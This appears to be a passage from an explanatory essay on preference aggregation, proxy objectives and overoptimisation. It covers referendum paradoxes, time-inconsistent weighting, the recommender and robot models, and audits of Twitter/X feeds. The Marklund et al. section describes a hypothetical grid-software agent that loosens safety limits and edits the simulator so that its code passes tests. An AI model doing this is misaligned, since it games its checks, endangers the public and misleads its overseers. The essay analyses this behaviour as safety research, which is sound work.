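| Dave | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pete | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mike | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, so they buy all three. Any of the other seven results, including buying nothing, would have been better for all of them. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) showed that majority voting on separate proposals can produce such an outcome, and reported a real example of a related paradox from a vote on the internet.

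Separability rules this out. It requires every set of proposals to be preferentially independent of the rest for each voter. Dave's preferences are not separable, because he wants the grill if they buy the table without the internet, but not if they buy both. If his preferences were separable and his favourite outcome were yes, yes, no, his least favourite would have to be the opposite (no, no, yes), so he could not rank buying everything last.

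Separability does not prevent every bad result. Suppose each voter gains 1 from each of the two proposals he supports and loses 3 from the one he opposes, whatever happens to the other proposals. These preferences are separable, and all three proposals still pass. Each voter ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, when rejecting all three would have given him 0. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, prove that with three or more proposals, or an even number of voters, no method that treats voters alike and decides each proposal separately by the same yes-or-no rule can guarantee that no other result is better for everyone. With two proposals and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only such method that can.

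In the example with gains and losses, the votes leave out how strongly people feel. If the three people could compare their utilities, they could add them up for each proposal. Each total would be −1, so they would correctly reject all three proposals. Deciding on each proposal separately works here because each person's utility is a sum over proposals. Dave, Pete and Mike would have to add up their utilities for whole combinations, even if those utilities were comparable.

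Separable preferences are also rare among the possible ones. With three yes-or-no proposals, there are 40,320 ways to rank the eight possible results without ties, and only 96 of them are separable. Real preferences aren't drawn at random, but *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) finds that an ordinary concern, the total cost, makes them nonseparable in all but extreme cases. Hodge and Schwallier (2006), in *How Does Separability Affect The Desirability Of Referendum Election Outcomes?*, simulated elections by computer and found very undesirable results in randomly generated elections as well as in contrived ones.

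One remedy is to vote on whole combinations of proposals, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of proposals. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2024) gives the example of 20 voters and ten yes-or-no proposals, which have 1,024 possible combinations. If each voter picks one at random, there is about an 83% chance that no combination gets more than one vote.

Voters can instead vote on the proposals one at a time, learning each result before the next vote. If the grill and the table have already passed, all three roommates vote against the internet. A result that would lose a majority vote against every alternative can never win this way, because the last vote is a choice between two complete results. But the roommates go without the internet only because it came last on the agenda.

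Sequential voting is safer if the proposals can be ordered so that, given the results so far, nobody's preference on a proposal depends on later ones. Xia, Lang and Ying take this condition from CP-nets and show in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* that it is much weaker than separability and preserves many of its benefits. They also give an example with three proposals where the condition fails, and voters who hope for the best at each step reach a result that everyone considers worse than four of the seven other possible results. The roommates' preferences fail the condition in any order, since whether each of them wants the first item depends on what they buy later.

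### Goals with different time preferences

Harsanyi's weights are fixed, which causes trouble if the people or goals differ in patience. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work gives 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

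| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work every day after that. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, are indifferent between two options whenever every goal is, and rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as they will tomorrow. None of these conditions concerns fairness. If the goals' discount factors differ, no Markovian reward (one that depends only on the present state and action) can represent such preferences.

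Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of two goals from tomorrow onwards. Their weighted sum is w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂ as seen from today and w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ as seen from tomorrow. For the agent to rank all plans consistently, the first sum must equal the second multiplied by some common discount factor γ. If V₁ and V₂ can vary separately, that requires γ₁ = γ₂ = γ.

Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. At every step, each goal's weight is multiplied by its discount factor. After a day of play, the weights in the example are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working every day is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per goal.

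This solution also ties the agent to the preferences it had on the first day. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work. If the two goals belong to a couple who share a household robot, the less patient partner soon has almost no influence on what it does. Pitis therefore suggests moving the weights partway back towards people's current weights at each step. In a variant of the example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. If each update gives 90% of the weight to the past and 10% to current preferences, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.105 by the first day's preferences, compared with 3.200 for working forever after the first day. The agent is no longer perfectly consistent, but that seems a minor drawback if it lets later preferences count.

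### When every member gains from joining

One can also use weights to combine agents that act at random. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it prefers the outcomes it makes more likely. They chose this measure because language models learn by increasing the log-probability of their training text. They then ask when several agents can merge into one that gives each of them more utility, by that agent's own measure, than acting alone.

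The two standard ways to merge distributions are linear and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and converting it back into probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a very low probability from one agent lowers the combined probability much more under logarithmic pooling than under linear pooling.

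Suppose one agent gives three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and another gives them 90%, 1% and 9%. With equal weights, the geometric means are 90%, 3% and 3%, which add up to 96%.

| Who acts | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Expected utility for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 90% | 9% or 1% | 1% or 9% | −0.358 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 |

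Both agents gain from the logarithmic pool and lose from the linear one. Lee and colleagues prove that under linear pooling, no member can gain without another losing. A linear pool acts like a lottery that picks one member and follows it. The member with the highest expected utility when acting alone cannot gain from this lottery, because following another member gives it no more than that other member would get by its own standards, which is no more than the first member gets alone.

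With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling also fails to make everyone gain. Suppose one agent gives the first outcome 60% and another gives it 80%. Both prefer that outcome, and its pooled probability lies between 60% and 80%, so the first agent gains and the second loses. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, as in the table, but for some groups no positive weights achieve this.

In the example, pooling helps because it makes the shared favourite more likely. Either agent could do better still by always choosing that outcome, which would give an expected utility of −0.105. Pooling is therefore an improvement only for agents that would otherwise keep acting at random in the same proportions.

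Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its component agents loses. They also prove that any agent can be split into any number of different agents whose logarithmic pool is the original. Finding one such split is therefore no evidence that a neural network contains those agents, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that the parts correspond to identifiable mechanisms in a trained model.

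## What happens when an incomplete account is optimised

Anyone who writes down what a person wants will leave something out. Suppose Ana asks a software agent to find her a job. She tells it accurately how she values pay and usefulness, but forgets to mention free time. Her full formula is pay + 2 × free hours + 3 × usefulness, and the agent uses pay + 3 × usefulness. Among her four offers, it picks the bank, which scores 139 on her full formula, only 5 less than the clinic. Then the agent searches more widely and finds a job that pays $100,000, with a usefulness of 8 and no free time. This job scores 124 on both formulas. The agent ranks it above the bank, which scores 99 on the agent's formula, but on Ana's formula it only ties with the council job, which she ranked last.

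The agent's formula is right about everything it includes, but it omits free time, and a wider search turned up more ways to give that time up. The formula does not reward a means as if it were an end, an error that Marklund and colleagues found could mislead an agent even when it was slight.

### Losing one component of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued informally in *Value is Fragile* that some omissions would ruin everything. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values reliably and in detail. He imagines three minds that each have nearly all of those values:

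- One lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever.
- One values the feelings people enjoy but not what the feelings are about. It feels as if it has made discoveries and helped friends, and does neither.
- One values everything except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky is not sure that such a mind is possible.)

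"A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that only some blows would do this.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent system would not see its goals as mistaken, because it would judge them by those same goals. He also argues that a successful mind need not get bored, though boredom evolved because it was useful. An efficient agent explores only as much as it needs to, then keeps using the best option it has found. This second argument shows that an agent can do without a human love of novelty, but it is less convincing about a world of many rivals and changing conditions, where agents that stopped exploring might lose out.

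How much harm an omission does also depends on how values combine. Suppose a good future has ten components, each at level 1, and one drops to 0. The total value falls to zero if it is the product of the ten, but only by a tenth if it is their sum. Yudkowsky's cases are persuasive because novelty and consciousness seem to multiply the worth of other things, and an adviser who wrongly assumed that values add would underestimate the loss. Omissions are unsafe even when values do add, because the system may take resources from whatever its objective leaves out.

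### When attributes compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Raising any attribute uses up part of a shared limit, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

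The person cannot change the world herself, so she works through a robot. She gives it a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The robot then increases the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

One example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four levels. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

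Suppose no level can fall below zero, the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). If it raises the first two equally and takes equally from the others, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
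| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, utility rises with the proxy, because revenue and engagement quality are scarce and easy to increase. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Here it begins at (5, 5, 5, 5), and the damage then accelerates. Gaining the last 1% of the proxy score removes almost 12% of the remaining utility, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see it level off while utility was falling fastest.

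Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled. They note that this alone may do no harm, since the lowest level might be tolerable.

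The second theorem gives conditions for unlimited harm. It requires that, for every level of utility, however low, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to any chosen level or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result does not depend on how the robot optimises. Conversely, if the boundedness condition fails, the robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning above a fixed level.

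The proof of the main part starts with the set of possible states whose utility is at least the chosen level. Boundedness guarantees that one of these states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still give up some of the omitted attribute to raise one that the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below the chosen level.

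A smaller example shows why the floor matters. Let x and y be changes from today's levels of income and rest, with x + y at most 0, and let utility be −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. Today's utility is −2. A robot that maximises income alone pushes rest down to its floor. With a floor of −3, utility ends at about −8, and with a floor of −10 it ends at about −1,024. A low enough floor lets utility fall below any given level. The recommender cannot do such damage, because its attributes cannot fall below zero.

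Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that are easier to check. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The second theorem's boundedness condition holds if utility and the constraint are both sums over attributes, if the resources needed per unit of each attribute never drop below some positive amount, and if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and tends towards zero. This example depends on diminishing returns. If utility were x + y, trading rest for income at the same rate would leave utility unchanged, and if it were 2x + y, maximising income would benefit the person without limit.

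### Testing the conditions

An incomplete objective often does no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that stronger optimisation does not always leave people with less of what they want, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Changing the recommender's numbers shows which of the model's assumptions matter most.

If the system starts from a poor state, (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4, it can raise revenue and engagement quality to 7 each before it reaches the limit. Utility is then 16, and optimising to the end lowers it only to 14.1. An incomplete objective can help a great deal while there are unused resources, but it becomes dangerous later.

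If the proxy also includes diversity, the system ends with three attributes at 5.8 and well-being at 0. This outcome has a value of 17.3, which is better than the starting value of 16 but below the best possible 20. Leaving out one attribute of four is therefore not harmful here, though it would be if well-being could fall far below zero.

Suppose good conversations always improve the community, so that well-being equals engagement quality. Optimising the original proxy then leads to revenue of 8.2, engagement quality and well-being of 4.1 each, and no diversity. Utility is 16.3 instead of 14.1. This protects well-being even though the proxy omits it, but only because the system cannot raise engagement quality without also raising well-being. A correlation in past data does not guarantee that constraint. A more capable system might find a way to raise measured engagement quality while well-being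 falls.

Suppose nobody benefits from more than 5 of anything. The starting state is then worth 12 and the final state 10, so overoptimisation is no less harmful if the proxy ignores this limit. If the proxy also stops counting at 5, the system gains nothing by going beyond (5, 5, 5, 5). A ceiling in the objective is a simple safeguard where people know roughly how much is enough.

**Separate resources.** Suppose revenue and engagement quality draw on one budget, which limits the sum of their squares to 50, and the other two attributes draw on another. The system reaches (5, 5, 7, 7), worth 24, as long as it leaves the other two alone, since it has no reason to change them. The model rules this out by assuming that all attributes draw on a single limited budget. That assumption is reasonable for a system with enough influence to redirect attention, money or land, but less so for a narrow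 tool.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can prevent overoptimisation. For these results they also assume that utility and the constraint are smooth, that gains diminish and that costs rise.

In the first, the robot has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level. The proxy is the person's own utility function with those levels fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The objective still rewards only a few attributes, but the robot's instructions now refer to the whole state of the world. This constraint can also block all progress. In the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves only 2 units of the budget for revenue and engagement quality, and (1, 1) is already the best way to use them.

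The second change is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because a robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy doesn't mention for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only guaranteed protection against such a robot is to switch it off at once. The proposal therefore also assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy.

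With an efficient robot, the person should mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy, because any improvement in that proxy near the current state is then a real improvement. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. Revenue and engagement quality start with a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being with 0.07, so the original proxy was the right choice for the starting state. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the person should stop. The mistake was keeping the same objective after the situation had changed.

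Combining the two changes reaches the best state. At each step the person mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7) she might first mention revenue and diversity. The robot moves both to 5, which gives (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. She then mentions engagement quality and well-being, and the robot reaches (5, 5, 5, 5).

These proofs show that a solution exists under generous assumptions. The robot must move slowly relative to the intervals between updates, and must not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective. To hold unmentioned attributes fixed, it has to recognise them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult because the set is large and unknown. The person must also know how much she cares about each attribute in the current state. But the designers left well-being out of the proxy because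 they could hardly measure it, which also makes it hard to notice that its sensitivity has risen. The example also assumes that losses can be reversed. If she checks late, at (7, 7, 1, 1), she can switch the proxy to diversity and well-being and go back, but in practice some losses are permanent.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy omits whole attributes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do without attributes and ask how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. With such an objective, a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it. The alternative is to judge the agent's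 actions directly, for example by how closely they match what people do.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two forms of ignorance. In the first, an agent chooses its policy with no information about the world or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. They call the best expected result of such a policy the contemporary value, because it is roughly what the designer has before deploying any AI. In the second, an agent knows the world thoroughly but maximises an objective that contains no information about the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call the best expected result of this kind the primordial value, and take it to be close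 to zero and much lower than the contemporary value.

The safety threshold lies between the two values, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic. A catastrophe by this definition is an outcome clearly worse than what an incompetent machine would have left behind, even if no one dies.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a huge blackout grows. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to do this, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted. The designers can close this loophole once they know about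 it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(T, B).

Here T is the safety threshold. B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. The letter p stands for the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

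D(T, B) = T·log₂(T/B) + (1 − T)·log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)).

The second factor, D, grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The first, 1/p, reflects the fact that this outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to list about 1/p safe outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one of them.

For the coding agent, an outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, more than any designer could supply.

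The formula can give much smaller numbers. If T is 0.5, B is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Making B a thousand times smaller adds only about 5 bits to D. The minimum would reach terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes were unimaginably rare, because the designer just has to narrow the possibilities to safe ones, not specify one outcome completely. The theorem gives a lower limit, so the real requirement could be far higher. Whether it is prohibitive depends on quantities the theorem doesn't specify.

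A more serious doubt concerns generalisation. The theorem assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of every other, so knowing that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences are not like this. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group are equally good and different groups are unrelated. The 1/p factor then depends on the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

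Much of the result depends on that last step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the factor stays at a million. If their chances are independent, at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and the factor drops to about 1.6. Real cases lie between these two. The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what the world makes possible, but people form many of their preferences by living in the world as it is.

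The result also applies only to objectives that someone fixes before the agent learns about its environment. A designer who can watch the agent, answer its questions and correct it does not have to supply all the information at the start. Marklund and colleagues propose this as a remedy but have not proved when it works. Their theorem does not cover systems that are trained for a limited time and then deployed without further learning, as AI systems often are. Such systems don't explicitly maximise anything once deployed, although some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did.

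### Limiting how hard the objective is pursued

If the objective is fixed and contains little information, the remaining option is to restrict the agent. Marklund and colleagues model this by having the agent maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a harmless baseline policy).

A small λ keeps the agent close to the baseline, and a large one lets it pursue the proxy almost without restraint. They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that some proxy and some value of λ together do better than the baseline, however few bits the designer can supply. It requires only that policies that look equally good to an ignorant agent sometimes differ in actual value.

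A three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the right amount of pressure can help. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature:

| Output | How often the system produces it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

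On the system's ordinary outputs, reward and quality correlate at 0.88, so the reward would pass a test on typical cases. But the worst output gets the highest reward. Suppose the system draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The average quality of the kept output is 0.74 with one draw and 0.84 with four. With 19 draws the improvement is gone, and with 100 the average is 0.47, because the rare third output is almost always among them.

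Developers already limit pressure in both of the ways that Marklund and colleagues mention, by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour or by stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds pessimistic rewards and combinations of several reward models, which can also reduce the damage. However, Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some proxy works, which may not be the designer's, and the improvement may be tiny. It also doesn't identify the right λ. In the example, knowing to stop at four draws would require measuring true quality, and anyone who could do that could have written a better reward. Restricting the agent also gives up some of the benefits that made a consequentialist objective attractive.

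### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media feeds are a well-studied everyday case of an incomplete objective. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement as a proxy for what users value. These included whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or spend two minutes on it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited the algorithm with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it. The chronological set controls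 for people's own choice of whom to follow. In standard deviations, the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones as follows:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
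| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Users said it was slightly better than a chronological feed overall, but worse for politics, where anger holds attention best. This result is much milder than the theorems describe, because optimising the proxy did not destroy what it left out.

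Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by those answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was happier, less angry and less partisan, mainly because it included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are also an incomplete account, since they omit any interest society has in people hearing the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more of their own side.

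The study has limits. It measured feeds at one point in time, its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and participants tired by the long survey may have answered carelessly. The re-ranking drew from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected.

A later study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests why what people engage with differs from what they value. It recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024, and used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as caring or tradition, each post expressed. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified.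 The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, probably because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues had engagement records with labelled values from only 149 participants, and say that this explanation still has to be tested in an experiment. If it is right, part of the problem is easier to fix than a missing value, because the platform could reduce the weight on replies.

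Other experiments have changed the objective directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured feeds around the values they wanted to see. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, so engagement did not indicate which posts matched those values. A team at Northwestern University (2026) analysed about 20 million posts over two months, comparing an engagement feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Milli and colleagues cite a similar finding, that showing hostile posts less prominently did not reduce likes and shares. In these cases the omitted value and the measured one conflicted little, so the platforms could improve one without making the other much worse.

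Regularly asking users what they want would be a version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updated objective, but their proof assumes that the person's utility function stays the same while the system works. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative, although earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. If a feed changes users' opinions, surveys used to correct the ranking will partly record the effects of the previous ranking.
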